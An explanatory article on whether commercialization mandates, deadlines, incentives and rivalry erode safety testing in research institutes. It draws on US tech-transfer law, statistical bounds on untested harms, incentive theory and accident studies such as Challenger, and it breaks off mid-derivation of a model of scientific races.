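# Tech-transfer pressure and the erosion of safety margins in applied research institutes

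## What are tech-transfer pressure and safety margins?

Technology transfer is the movement of research results from the institute that produced them into products, companies or operational use. For example, a university might license a patented molecule to a drug company, or an army might issue a prototype drone to its soldiers, which armed forces call fielding. Governments have long encouraged this, on the reasonable view that publicly funded research should benefit the public. Tech-transfer pressure is any mandate, deadline, reward or rivalry that pushes an institute to commercialize or field its research sooner. The worry is that this pressure reduces the safety margin, which is the time, money, evidence and authority to halt work that a project has beyond the minimum it needs to ship. Whether it does so is harder to establish than it seems.

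### The institutes and the path to use

An applied research institute is an organization whose main work is turning knowledge into usable technology. Examples include university research centers, government laboratories, industrial laboratories (including those of AI companies), and contract institutes such as Germany's Fraunhofer institutes, which do research to order for companies and ministries. They differ in who pays and who does the work. US agencies distinguish intramural research, which their own employees do in government facilities, from extramural research, which universities, firms and others do with federal money. Many institutes receive both public and contract funds.

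A laboratory result shows that an effect can occur, and a prototype shows that a device, compound or program can produce it outside the original experiment. Validation then checks whether the technology does what its makers claim, without unacceptable harm, under the conditions in which people will use it. For a drug, this means animal studies and three phases of clinical trials, from small groups up to hundreds or thousands of patients. For a weapon, it includes operational testing, in which typical users try the system in realistic conditions. In principle, general use begins only after validation. In practice, a failed test sends the design back to the prototype stage, so a schedule with time for only one round of tests leaves no time to fix the design and test it again.

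One institute need not do all of this. Universities often license inventions early and leave most of the validation to the licensee. If pressure on a university reduces a safety margin, that margin may belong to a company several steps away.

### The laws of 1980 and 1982

Two American laws passed in 1980 made commercialization something the government expected of institutes, where it had previously been optional. The Bayh-Dole Act lets universities, other nonprofit organizations and small firms keep the patents on inventions they make with federal money. Congress's aim, according to the U.S. Code's *Title 35—Patents*, was to "promote the utilization of inventions arising from federally supported research or development".

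That right comes with conditions under the current U.S. Code. A university must disclose each invention to the funding agency, choose within two years of disclosure whether to keep title, and file for a patent before the one-year grace period after publication ends. If it misses these deadlines, the government may take title. The university must share royalties with the inventor and, after expenses, spend the rest on research or education. The agency may also ask for regular reports on efforts by the university and its licensees to put the invention to use.

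The government's power to "march in" and have the invention licensed to others stands behind these terms. *Section by Section Analysis of the Bayh Dole Act* (2026), from UNeMed, the tech-transfer company of the University of Nebraska Medical Center, lists as the first ground for doing so a failure to take "effective steps to achieve practical application" within a reasonable time. This ground applies to the patent's owner, normally the university, and not to the licensee. Congress defined practical application as making or operating the invention so that it is demonstrably in use and the public can get its benefits on reasonable terms, as far as law and regulation permit. The definition contains no safety test, so safety is left to other law, such as drug regulation, or to the owner and licensee where there is no such law.

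The Stevenson-Wydler Technology Innovation Act, also passed in 1980, required each federal laboratory to set up an office to find outside uses for its research. Congress strengthened the act's language in 1986, giving federal scientists a duty to pursue transfer, which for university scientists is an opportunity with conditions attached. Since then, the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* has made transfer "a responsibility of each laboratory science and engineering professional", so far as the laboratory's mission allows, and has required directors to ensure that transfer efforts count in a scientist's favor in promotion and evaluation.

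In 1982 Congress passed the Small Business Innovation Development Act, which created the Small Business Innovation Research program (SBIR). The program requires agencies with large extramural research budgets to reserve a share for small companies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs* (2025), the share was 3.2% in fiscal year 2025, and awards came to $4.4 billion in fiscal 2022. Phase I pays for feasibility work and Phase II for prototypes. Phase III is commercialization, which the program does not fund. The rules on who wins awards take past commercial success into account.

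Other countries have made similar changes. In 2002, Germany ended the privilege that let professors own their inventions and gave universities the right to claim and license them.

### Four sources of pressure

Mandates and metrics are the most visible source of tech-transfer pressure. Federal agencies that run laboratories must report each year on patents sought and received, licenses that earn royalties, total royalty income, and how long it takes to sign a license after a company requests one in writing. Agencies may add other measures they find relevant, but Congress did not require them to count tests run or harms found. A laboratory that held a technology back for another year of validation would look slower on these measures and no better on any of them.

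Deadlines can constrain work even when nobody is measuring performance. The Bayh-Dole Act's deadlines apply to paperwork, and an inventor can patent something that nobody has tested for safety. Other deadlines directly limit the time for safety work. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a drug may go on sale, has about ten months for a standard review. A general may order a weapon into service by a given year, or a company may announce a launch date before its testers have finished.

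Royalties, shares in a start-up and the hope of the next contract create conflicts of interest, in which a financial or career stake could bias a judgment about risk. The National Academies' *Influence of Technology Transfer on University Research Norms and Practices* distinguishes the conflicts of individual researchers from those of institutions, which arise when a university's senior officials, trustees or units have an interest in a company with a stake in a researcher's project. Institutional conflicts are more troublesome for safety because the body that can halt a study may also gain from continuing it.

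Rivalry can create pressure without any payment. Scientists compete for credit, firms for markets and states for military advantage. Scholars also find rivalry the hardest source of pressure to isolate. The National Academies committee noted that competition for reputation among scientists had intensified alongside commercialization and may push behavior in the same direction. It also noted that complaints about the race for priority were older than Bayh-Dole. A change in researchers' conduct after 1980 is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that the laws passed that year caused it.

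Several sources of pressure usually act together. A professor faces all four if they own shares in a start-up, their grant is about to end, a competitor is close behind and their university counts patents. It is still useful to distinguish the sources, because a rule that makes the professor disclose the shares will not ease the pressure from the grant deadline.

### Measuring a safety margin

Four parts of a safety margin can be measured. Test time is the interval between the first testable version and the decision to release. The test budget is the money or staff the project devotes to validation. Sample size is the number of patients, test firings, flights or trial runs behind the safety claim. The power to stop is the authority of a named person or body to halt the project. An observer can record who holds this power, whether they answer to someone with a launch target, and how often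 anyone has used it.

These parts do not always change together. A team with better instruments may learn more in three months than another learns in six, so a shorter test is not always weaker. Sample size is more directly tied to the strength of the evidence than test length is.

The margin also depends on the minimum a project needs to ship. For drugs, the FDA's *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995), a guideline agreed with European and Japanese regulators, sets the usual expectation at about 1,500 patients in total for a long-term treatment of a condition that is not life-threatening, with 300 to 600 treated for six months and at least 100 for a year. A company that follows 400 patients for a year has gone well past the one-year minimum. In a field with no such guideline, the minimum is whatever managers or customers will accept, so the margin can shrink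 without anyone breaking a rule.

### What testing buys: the rule of three

If a team tries a product on n people and none of them suffers a particular harm, the true rate of that harm may still be above zero. If the rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, since any higher rate would produce at least one case more than 95% of the time. For small p, solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives np ≈ 3, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the upper bound is about 3/n.

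This is the "rule of three". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting no deaths in a series of operations, and said it was valid for n above 30. A team that sees no harm in 300 patients can rule out only harm rates above about 1%. To rule out rates above 0.1%, it needs 3,000 patients without harm.

| Trials with no harm seen | 95% upper bound on the rate | Chance that a harm with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 never appears |
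|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 300 | 1% | 74% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 22% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

According to the 1995 guideline, the source of the first row's bound, 100 patients followed for a year without a serious event give reasonable assurance that the yearly rate is no higher than 3%. Under the guideline, testing before approval is not expected to characterize harms rarer than 1 in 1,000. A harm at exactly that rate would affect about 1,000 of every million people treated.

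When a test finds no harm, halving the number of trials doubles the rate of harm that could have gone unseen. This loss is invisible at the time because the result is the same, no harm observed, whether or not the test was shortened.

The bound is also only as reliable as the trials behind it. When a study finds no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a paper on method, asks how thoroughly the researchers searched for harm, and how many patients they followed for how long. The trials also need to be independent, because a thousand runs of the same software on nearly identical inputs may provide only as much evidence as a few dozen different ones. Changing the design after testing weakens the claim that the old trials describe the new product. For harms that also occur without the product, such as heart attacks, a team needs a comparison group, and the rule of three no longer applies.

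### What would count as evidence

Less safety work and more harm afterwards are separate findings, and either can occur without the other. A project may drop a month of tests without hurting anyone, because the tests were redundant or the team was lucky. Harm may also rise with no cut in testing when a product reaches more people. In *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005), the FDA wrote that it expects some risks of even a rigorously tested drug to emerge only after approval, once tens of thousands or millions of patients take it. A postmarket safety event, meaning a safety withdrawal, new boxed warning or official safety notice after approval, therefore does not prove that anyone rushed.

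Safety work can also be postponed, and it is lost if nobody finishes it. Under the 1995 guideline, companies may submit one-year patient data after approval in the European Union, but must submit them before approval in the United States and Japan.

Moore and Furberg (2014), in *Development times, clinical testing, postmarket follow-up, and safety risks*, examined the 20 therapeutic drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. By 2013, companies had fulfilled only 26 of the 85 study commitments that the agency had required of them. The eight drugs given expedited review spent a median of 5.1 years in clinical development, against 7.5 for the twelve given standard review. Companies tested the expedited drugs for efficacy in a median of 104 patients on the drug, against 580 for the standard-review drugs. If those had been the only patients, and none had shown a given harm, the rule of three would put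 the 95% upper bound on its rate near 2.9% for the expedited drugs and 0.5% for the others.

It is much weaker evidence that speed made them more dangerous. The FDA had judged the eight innovative enough to deserve faster review, and regulators knowingly accept smaller safety databases and more uncertainty for life-threatening diseases with no satisfactory treatment. The fast group therefore differs from the slow group in ways that affect harm regardless of speed. Epidemiologists call a closely related problem confounding by indication. In *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024) give the example of antidepressants, which can appear to cause suicidal thoughts because doctors prescribe them to people with more severe depression.

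The resulting error can run in either direction. Sicker patients and unfamiliar chemistry make fast drugs look worse than speed alone would, but fast drugs may look better if officials reserve speed for the most promising candidates. In *Special FDA designations for drug development*, Michaeli, Michaeli and colleagues (2023) reported that 55% of the new drugs approved from 2003 to 2022 had priority review, a shortened FDA review. They concluded from the wider literature that drugs on the special pathways have more unrecognized side effects and also bring patients greater benefit. Selection could account for part of both findings. The same selection problem applies to weapons that commanders want urgently and to AI models that a company thinks will beat a rival's.

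A more telling comparison needs projects that sped up for reasons unrelated to their own urgency or promise. It could use a new statutory deadline that applies to every application, or an arbitrary date that separates otherwise similar projects. Within a single project, an investigator can compare the original test plan with the tests the team actually ran, and ask who approved the difference and when. This shows directly what safety work was lost, but not the consequences. Where no such records exist, the evidence is limited to case histories and surveys. Both can show that people cut tests under pressure, but case histories cannot show how often this happens, and survey results depend on what people are willing to admit.

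## Why would a push to market cut into safety work, and why might it not?

An institute may lose part of its safety margin because a manager decides that an early launch is worth the risk. It may also lose it without anyone making that decision, and theorists have written mostly about this possibility. Their explanations come from the economics of pay, the scheduling of software projects, and research on industrial and space accidents. None of these theorists had technology transfer in mind, but extending their ideas to a university spin-off or a government laboratory is fairly natural. However, there is a good argument that selling a product exposes it to more testing than it would otherwise get.

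### Rewarding what is easy to measure

In economics, a principal pays an agent to do work. Most earlier models gave the agent a single task and were used to work out how strongly to reward it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the agent several tasks that draw on the same time and attention, and the principal can measure only some of them. Pay then not only encourages hard work but also steers attention toward whatever it rewards.

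They worked this out for a homeowner and a building contractor. The homeowner wants the job finished on time, which anyone can check, and done with care, which the homeowner cannot measure. Suppose that a job done without any care is worthless, and that the contractor minds only the total hours, not how they are divided. For a fixed wage, the contractor will willingly work up to some number of hours and divide them as the homeowner asks. If the homeowner adds even a small bonus for punctuality, the contractor earns more by moving hours from care to speed, and so moves them all, which makes the job worthless. The best contract therefore has no bonus. This holds even for a contractor who does not mind risk, although risk aversion was the standard explanation for weak incentives.

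In an applied research institute, a demonstration, license or launch is like punctuality, and validation is like care. US federal laboratories fit this pattern, since they must report how many licenses they grant but not how many tests they run.

The result depends on the two tasks competing for the same hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom also treat the general case, in which the agent does some of the unmeasured work without extra pay. If the principal can measure the demonstration exactly and cannot measure validation at all, the best reward rate for demonstration is

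α = B_d − B_v · (C_dv / C_vv)

Here B_d and B_v are the values of a little more demonstration work and a little more validation. C_dv is how much extra demonstration work raises the cost of the next hour of validation, and C_vv is how fast that cost rises with validation itself. When the tasks compete, C_dv is positive, and the best reward for demonstration work is lower than its value alone would justify and can even be negative. When they help each other, as when a test rig built for a demonstration also serves for validation, C_dv is negative and a stronger reward for demonstration work benefits both.

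Whether a push to market cuts into safety work depends as much on how well that work can be measured as on competition. Deadline bonuses are common in commercial construction, and Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute this to buyers being able to specify and check quality. By the same reasoning, a launch bonus should do less damage in a drug company, where a regulator sets how many patients a trial is expected to include, than in a field where nobody has defined an adequate test.

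The following illustration shows a milder version of the effect. Suppose a lab has 12 months to divide between d months of demonstration and v months of validation, and chooses the split that maximizes a·ln(d) + b·ln(v). The weights a and b stand for how strongly funders, managers and buyers reward each task. The logarithms mean that each further month on a task adds less than the month before. At the best split, a little more time on either task adds the same amount, so a/d = b/v. Combining this with d + v = 12 gives

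v = 12b / (a + b)

A lab that gives demonstration (a) and validation (b) equal weight spends 6 months on validation. If a new licensing target raises a until a = 3b, validation falls to 3 months. The staff care about safety as much as before, since b has not changed.

Validation can also put a project's funding at risk. *A More Constructive Test Approach Is Key to Better Weapon System Outcomes* (2000), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, compared weapons programs with leading companies. In the weapons programs, a manager could lose the next increment of funding after a failed test, so managers had reason to postpone difficult tests and limit open discussion of the results. An older GAO report, *Effectiveness of DOD Development Test and Evaluation*, had listed fear of such consequences among the causes of inadequate testing, along with expense, time and the difficulty of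 staging tests.

### Validation at the end of the schedule

Even if the rewards are balanced, a plan can leave too little time for validation because it comes last. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, the computer scientist Fred Brooks (1975) recommended giving a third of a software schedule to planning, a sixth to writing code and half to testing. Few of the projects he examined had planned for that much testing, but most ended up spending half of their actual time on it. Many were on schedule until final system testing.

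Delay at that stage comes as a surprise, because nothing earlier revealed it. The project has its full staff and its highest daily cost, and other people's plans depend on delivery. Extra staff do not help much, because the team often has to find one error before it can find the next, and people who are already busy have to train the newcomers. A manager can then reschedule or deliberately cut down the product. Otherwise, Brooks warned, the team will quietly cut it down through "hasty design and incomplete testing". He drew this from his own experience of projects, not a survey, but the logic applies to any work that can be tested only once it is finished.

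In a hypothetical 12-month plan, building takes 8 months and validation takes the last 4. If the sponsor moves the deadline to month 9 and building still takes 8 months, one month remains for validation. A 25% cut to the schedule has then cut validation by 75%. In general, if validation takes up a share s of the plan and the sponsor cuts a fraction c of the whole, validation shrinks by a fraction c/s, until none is left. Here c/s is ¼ divided by ⅓, or ¾.

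If the team can make 75 independent test runs a month, the rule of three translates the lost months into risk:

| Deadline | Months left for validation | Test runs | 95% upper bound on the rate of harm, if no run shows any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 12 | 4 | 300 | 1% |
| Month 11 | 3 | 225 | 1.3% |
| Month 10 | 2 | 150 | 2% |
| Month 9 | 1 | 75 | 4% |

A lab that shortened both stages in proportion would have kept three months of validation, so two of the three lost months are due to the order of the work and not to the shorter schedule itself. A building stage that overran by three months against a fixed 12-month deadline would also cut validation by three months.

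The US president's next aircraft, the VC-25B, is in a similar position. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026), program officials told GAO that the compressed testing schedule remained the program's biggest risk. Work that comes before testing, including detailed interior design and wire bundle production, was still unfinished.

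The US Army developed the THAAD missile system to destroy incoming ballistic missiles. Under pressure to field it early, managers cut back ground tests of its components and overruled the testers who objected, expecting to learn what they needed from test flights. Eight flight tests in a row then failed, some of them from faults that GAO said ordinary ground tests could have found. Development took eight years instead of four. The case is good evidence that deadlines lead managers to cut tests, but not that a dangerous product reached its users, because the flight tests stayed in the plan and their failures held the program back.

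The mechanism also depends on validation coming last, and institutes can choose to validate earlier. GAO (2025) now associates faster development of complex weapons with repeated rounds of building and testing. A team that works this way finds fewer unexpected problems at the end.

### Drift toward the boundary

Jens Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) describes how years of ordinary economizing affect an organization, whereas deadlines and bonuses act on a single project. Rasmussen pictured the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three edges. Beyond the first, the organization fails financially. Beyond the second, the workload is more than people will accept. Beyond the third, performance is no longer acceptable and accidents become likely. Staff constantly try small variations in how they work, which he compared to the random motion of molecules in a gas.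 Managers push these variations away from financial failure, and staff steer them away from overwork. Both pressures move the work toward the third edge.

Rasmussen argues that people often fail to notice shrinking safety margins and restore them because hazardous systems have several layers of protection, so breaching one has no visible effect. If a lab has three independent checks that each miss one flaw in ten, one flaw in a thousand gets past all three. If the lab drops a check, one in a hundred gets through, but a lab that ships a few products a year could easily go years without seeing a difference. Whether one department can safely relax its precautions also depends on what other departments have already relaxed, which it may not know. A clinical team might shorten a trial because colleagues will monitor patients after the launch, while those colleagues cut back the monitoring because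 there has been a trial.

Rasmussen found this pattern in the capsizing of a ferry at the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. At different times, different people in the shipping business had made decisions about loading, passenger numbers, crew hours and docking, each trying to save money or time in their own part of the work. None of them could see how the decisions combined. Rasmussen read the court reports on the disasters at Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl the same way.

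Rasmussen's cases are all accidents. An organization that economized for decades without harming anyone does not end up in a court report, so the cases cannot show how often drift ends badly or how often something stops it. His diagram shows why erosion is likely under steady pressure, but it has no quantities from which to estimate a rate.

Rasmussen thought it more promising to find the limit of safe operation and make it visible to the people doing the work than to rely on safety campaigns or wider margins. Campaigns counter the drift only while someone keeps them up, and people who gain a wider margin tend to adapt and use it up, much as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. Operating close to a known limit could be safer than demanding a large margin that pressure will wear away unpredictably. On this view, cutting validation both reduces the margin and makes it harder for an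 institute to learn where the limit is.

### How a warning becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, and found that the most controversial alleged rule violations had followed the agency's own procedures. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) recounts that she had expected to find wrongdoing. The presidential commission on the accident had described managers who broke rules to keep to the schedule, but her research, which drew on more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, did not support that explanation. For instance, outsiders took a "waiver" to mean that managers had ignored a rule, when it was a signed document recording that engineers had completed an extra review.

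Vaughan instead found a sequence of decisions that repeated from flight to flight. Engineers discovered unexpected damage to the rubber-like seals in the booster rockets and treated it as a possible sign of danger. They analyzed it and concluded that the risk was acceptable, which established a numerical standard. The next flight returned safely, and the standard became a precedent for flying with similar damage. When worse damage appeared, they repeated these steps. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance.

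Her explanation has three parts. The "production of culture" is the process just described, by which a working group comes to believe that a flaw is safe. The "culture of production" is the wider setting that made the process seem reasonable. Congress and the White House had cut NASA's budgets and made efficiency the measure of success, and engineers are trained to expect compromises among cost, schedule and safety. "Structural secrecy" is the way information about a problem gets lost as it passes up through an organization's layers, without anybody concealing it. Reviews that began at the lowest level with thick packets of charts and day-long arguments had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes by the time they reached the top.

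One of her interviews links this to the economics of rewards. The manager of the booster project said that he spent far more time on the parachutes than on the seals. If the parachutes failed, the boosters sank and NASA lost expensive hardware, whereas damage to the seals "didn't have serious economic consequences".

Limited testing made the Challenger launch harder to stop. Engineers warned against launching in the cold, but they did not have enough data to persuade NASA's managers that it was unsafe, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. When a team must show that a product is dangerous before it can delay a launch, each test it skips makes a delay harder to justify.

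NASA did not always give in to schedule pressure. It often delayed launches, and the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had earlier brought about a two-month delay. Vaughan also based her theory on a single agency. She warned in 1996 that the causes remained and that another accident would follow. The loss of Columbia in 2003 bore her out, though again at NASA. The theory's main practical consequence is that investigators of an institute may find no broken rules, because staff followed every procedure while the procedures came to allow the risk.

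### Reasons to expect more scrutiny

Robert Gourdie, a biomedical researcher at Virginia Tech, disputes the idea that commercialization weakens rigor. Virginia Tech's *Innovation at a crossroads* summarizes his February 2026 commentary in *Nature Biotechnology*. He argues that discoveries headed to market are checked by people who never review purely academic findings. Investors examine the data before they commit money, regulators examine it before they allow sales, and contract research organizations, which run studies for a fee, repeat the work independently. He accepts that conflicts of interest are inherent in innovation, and thinks what matters is whether institutions disclose and manage them. He also considers leaving promising discoveries in journals the greater ethical failure, and such delay can harm patients too.

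Gourdie has a financial interest in the conclusion. Virginia Tech discloses that he co-founded and holds shares in several biotechnology companies that are developing treatments from his laboratory, including The Tiny Cargo Company, Acomhal Research and Xequel Bio. He may still be right, and he has been through the process he describes, but his stake is a reason to want evidence from people without shares.

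Some of that evidence comes from companies that learned to test more because failures cost them money. In the 1990s a flaw in Intel's Pentium processor cost the company about $500 million in replacements. According to GAO, Intel then reorganized its testing, encouraged staff to look for errors and had over 600 outside users try the Pentium Pro before its release. The later processors took no longer to develop than the first Pentium, though they were many times more complex. Boeing also changed its approach after its 747-400 was late and needed 300 engineers to fix problems the company had missed earlier. It tested the 777-200 much more thoroughly and reduced changes, errors and rework by more than 60%. Those tests also won the plane approval for overseas flights without the usual two years of service.

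In these companies, testing and speed went together. GAO attributed the difference from weapons programs to what each manager had to lose. A weapons program could survive being late and over cost, but a company spends its own money, its customers can go elsewhere, and repairs and returns reduce its profit. Once a company commits to a product, it usually commits to the whole development, so one bad test result does not threaten the budget and nobody needs to hide it.

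In the 12-month lab example, this argument concerns b, the weight on validation. The push to market may triple the weight on demonstration, but if the cost of a failed product also triples b, v returns to 6 months. Liability raises b because courts can make a company pay for injuries. Well-informed investors raise it too, because a hidden flaw would destroy the value of their shares.

This argument has limits. GAO chose its companies because they were leaders, and it said that they did not represent industry as a whole. Nearly all of them had also suffered serious late problems before they improved, so earlier customers bore the consequences. The market could readily punish the Pentium's flaw because it was the same in every chip, customers could demonstrate it, and Intel was clearly at fault. A drug that slightly raises the rate of heart attacks is harder to punish, because no individual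 patient can show that the drug was the cause. A start-up cannot pay out more than it owns, and its founders may have sold their shares before the harm appears. Investors care about defects that will surface while they hold the stock, but not necessarily about later ones.

### What each account predicts

The two accounts agree about much of the easy territory. Where faults are quick to appear and simple to trace, Holmstrom and Milgrom's model allows strong rewards for speed, and the market argument also leads one to expect careful testing. Intel's later processors are therefore consistent with both. The accounts give different answers in other situations:

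| Situation | If pressure erodes safety work | If scrutiny and the cost of failure protect it |
|---|---|---|
| Building runs late and a launch date is close | The date holds and validation shrinks | The date moves, or the company launches a more limited product |
| The institute strengthens its reward for launching | Validation falls, most of all for harms that are hard to measure | Validation holds or rises, because a failed launch forfeits the reward |
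| A product line has a long record without accidents | Limits loosen and each new version gets less testing | Testing grows with the number of customers a fault would reach |
| Harm would be slow or hard to trace, and no regulator sets a minimum | Testing is thin | Testing is still substantial, because investors and buyers insist on it |

The last situation is the hardest for the market account because, with no regulator or angry customers, only investors and buyers are left to demand tests. The third is the most useful for studying a single institute over time because it requires only a count of the tests behind each release.

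Part of the disagreement arises because the two sides compare different things. Gourdie compares research that enters the commercial pipeline with research that stays in the university, and it is quite plausible that the commercial project gets more outside checking. In the theories of pressure, the comparison is between a hurried project and the same project given more time. Both sides could be right about the same company. It might repeat an academic experiment that nobody else would have repeated, and then, with its money running out, follow patients for three months instead of the planned twelve.

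## Do licensing goals and races for credit lower the quality of research?

Economists and sociologists who have studied universities since the Bayh-Dole Act have rarely been able to compare hurried projects with unhurried ones. Most have counted patents, papers or refused requests for laboratory materials, which measure how openly scientists share results and which topics they choose. A few have measured the quality of the work. None of the main studies recorded how much safety testing an invention received. The best evidence that haste lowers quality comes from protein research, where scientists race for credit rather than license income.

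### How finished an invention is when a university licenses it

Universities license most of their inventions long before anyone could know whether they are safe. *Proofs and Prototypes for Sale* (Jensen and Thursby, 2001) surveyed the technology transfer offices of 62 American research universities about inventions they had licensed between 1991 and 1995. These offices evaluate faculty inventions, apply for patents and look for companies to license them. The categories below overlap, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

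| State of the invention when the university licensed it | Share of licenses |
|---|---|
| Proof of concept, no prototype | 48% |
| Prototype, but only at laboratory scale | 29% |
| Some animal data | 25% |
| Some clinical data | 5% |
| Manufacturing known to be feasible | 8% |
| Ready for practical or commercial use | 12% |

Most of the ready-to-use inventions were software or reagents, the chemicals and biological materials used in lab experiments. For 71% of licensed inventions, the offices thought the company would need the inventor's help to succeed.

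Most of the validation is therefore still to be done when the company takes over. Jensen and Thursby did not ask what testing the companies later did.

Jensen and Thursby asked managers of the offices to rate the importance of five outcomes: license revenue, licenses signed, inventions commercialized, research sponsored by companies, and patents. The managers rated revenue highest and believed university administrators did too, but they thought faculty cared most about sponsored research. Jensen and Thursby chose these outcomes because offices in a trial run of the survey used them to judge their own success. None of the outcomes depends on whether an invention turned out to be safe, so the offices are a fair example of the situation Holmstrom and Milgrom described, in which rewards follow the part of the job that is easy to count.

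The way universities pay inventors also creates a conflict of interest. Jensen and Thursby reasoned that an inventor who receives only a lump sum earns the same whether or not they keep working on the invention, and may well return to more interesting research. Royalties or company shares solve this problem because they pay out only if the product succeeds. On average, inventors at the surveyed universities were entitled to 40% of the net revenue from a patented invention, and 23% of licenses included shares in the company. Royalties and shares keep the most knowledgeable person involved in development, but they also give that person a financial stake in good results, so the conflict of interest is to some extent unavoidable if the invention is to be developed at all.

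Scientists also decide how far to develop an invention before telling the office about it. *The Disclosure and Licensing of University Inventions* (Jensen, Thursby and Thursby, 2003) uses the same survey to study this choice, which affects the terms of the license.

The survey describes the early 1990s, and universities now license far more. Thursby and Thursby (2010) compared 119 American nonprofit institutions that reported figures for both 1996 and 2007. The average institution's annual invention disclosures rose from 67 to 131, its new patent applications from 23 to 78, and its license and option agreements from 19 to 34. If the share of unproven inventions stayed about the same, companies were taking on many more of them.

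### Patents, publication and openness

Critics of Bayh-Dole feared that scientists who patented would publish less, or publish worse work. Azoulay, Ding and Stuart (2009) tested this on 3,862 academic life scientists in *The Impact of Academic Patenting on the Rate, Quality and Direction*. Productive scientists are more likely to patent in the first place, so the researchers estimated how likely each scientist was to patent in each year, given their record, and gave more weight to those whose choice to patent or not was unlikely. This weighting makes patenters and non-patenters similar in everything the researchers recorded, but it cannot correct for unrecorded differences, such as ambition.

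Azoulay, Ding and Stuart found that scientists who patented went on to publish more papers. They reported no effect on the quality of those papers in their working paper (2006) and a weak positive effect in the published version. They also found signs that patenters moved toward topics of commercial interest. Patenters wrote more papers with company scientists, published in journals that carried more work from companies, and used more title words typical of scientists who already held patents.

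Azoulay and colleagues measured quality by the average impact factor of the journals a scientist published in, which reflects how often other scientists cite a journal's articles, and by how often the scientist was first or last author, the positions that carry most credit in the life sciences. A paper with a wrong result can score well on both measures. In structural biology, wrong results may even be more likely to appear in prominent journals. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, cite earlier work by Brown and Ramaswamy showing that protein structures in top general-interest journals tended to be of lower quality than those in specialist journals. Azoulay and colleagues give good reason to think that patenting does not reduce scientists' output, but they did not test whether it makes the work less sound.

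The National Academies committee that reviewed this literature in 2011 also found little cause for concern about publication. Most studies had found no harm to research output, and those that did found it only among the few professors who engaged in commercial activity repeatedly. Publication delays were modest. In a survey of companies that sponsored university research, half sought a clause allowing delay in 90% of their contracts, and the average delay was four months.

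The committee was more worried about access to research materials, such as cell lines, which another laboratory may need to repeat an experiment. Campbell and colleagues had found that academic geneticists refused 10% of requests for materials between 1997 and 1999. Walsh, Cho and Cohen found a refusal rate of 18% among academic biomedical researchers for 2003 and 2004, and about half of them had met at least one refusal in two years. The rise is uncertain because the two surveys covered different groups. It is also unclear whether commerce was to blame, though any refusal can prevent someone from checking a result, whatever the motive. Academics most often said that they refused because of the effort involved or to protect their own publications, while company scientists cited commercial value.

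Licensing interfered with validation most directly in genetic testing. Mildred Cho and colleagues interviewed 122 directors of clinical laboratories, and 65% said that a patent or license holder had contacted them about possible infringement. Thirty laboratories had stopped offering at least one test. The committee pointed out that when one company holds an exclusive license, patients may be unable to get a second opinion and other laboratories have less chance to verify the test. This evidence is the closest the licensing literature comes to measuring a loss of validation. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled that naturally occurring genes cannot be patented, so the obstacle is now smaller.

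### The argument about premature use

In *The commercialization of university-based research*, Caulfield and Ogbogu (2015) make the most direct case that commercialization leads people to use research too early. They begin with politicians and funders, who expect research to yield products soon, although studies of biomedical research suggest that getting from laboratory to market takes decades. If prominent people insist that it can be quick, scientists have reason to promise early results, patients come to expect them, and someone may offer a treatment before anyone has shown that it works. Regulators then face public demand for access as well as commercial pressure.

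Caulfield and Ogbogu mention two areas where this may have happened, gene therapy and the international market in unproven stem cell treatments. In gene therapy, other scholars have linked commercial incentives to premature trials, most famously the one in which the teenager Jesse Gelsinger died. The FDA has gone to court over unproven stem cell treatments, partly because patients wanted them. The market for these treatments counts against Robert Gourdie's view that investors and regulators check commercial research more closely than academic research, because a clinic can sell directly to patients and avoid both. It is also weak evidence against universities, because Caulfield and Ogbogu acknowledge that it is unclear how far the push for quick commercialization drives these sales.

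In a 2014 Pew Research Center poll of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), 47% said that pressure to develop marketable products had an undue influence on the direction of research, and 69% said the same of a focus on projects expected to yield quick results. In a small survey of Canadian stem cell researchers, 76% agreed that pressure to commercialize and translate research could affect public trust in their work or its funding. The Pew questions were about the choice of research topics, and the Canadian question was about possible effects on reputation. None of the three was about whether anyone had skipped a test or used a treatment too soon.

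Caulfield and Ogbogu acknowledge that many of the risks need further research to confirm that they exist, and they ask only that policymakers discuss them alongside the benefits. They also argue that the evidence for the benefits is no better. For example, the commercialization work of all Canadian universities together earned a surplus of only $2.1 million in 2010, after direct costs. This is a fair criticism of how governments justify the policy, but poor evidence for a benefit does not make a risk more likely. Their claim about premature use remains a plausible argument with a few examples.

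### Racing to solve a protein

Hill and Stein come much closer to comparing hurried and unhurried work. They studied scientists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which drug designers use to find molecules that will fit. In X-ray crystallography, the usual method, a team grows a crystal of the protein, fires X-rays at it, and builds an atomic model that fits the resulting pattern. The team then deposits the model in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores every structure by the same technical standards.

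In one theory of scientific competition, a scientist chooses how long to work on a project before publishing. More time improves the work but raises the risk that a rival will publish first. Scientists put more effort into starting important projects, so these attract more rivals and are rushed the most.

A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose a project is worth P to the scientist, and its quality after m years is mᵃ, where a lies between 0 and 1, so that each extra year adds less than the one before. Waiting reduces the value of the project at a rate ρ per year. A rival may publish first at a rate λ per year, leaving the scientist with nothing. The expected value of publishing after m years is then

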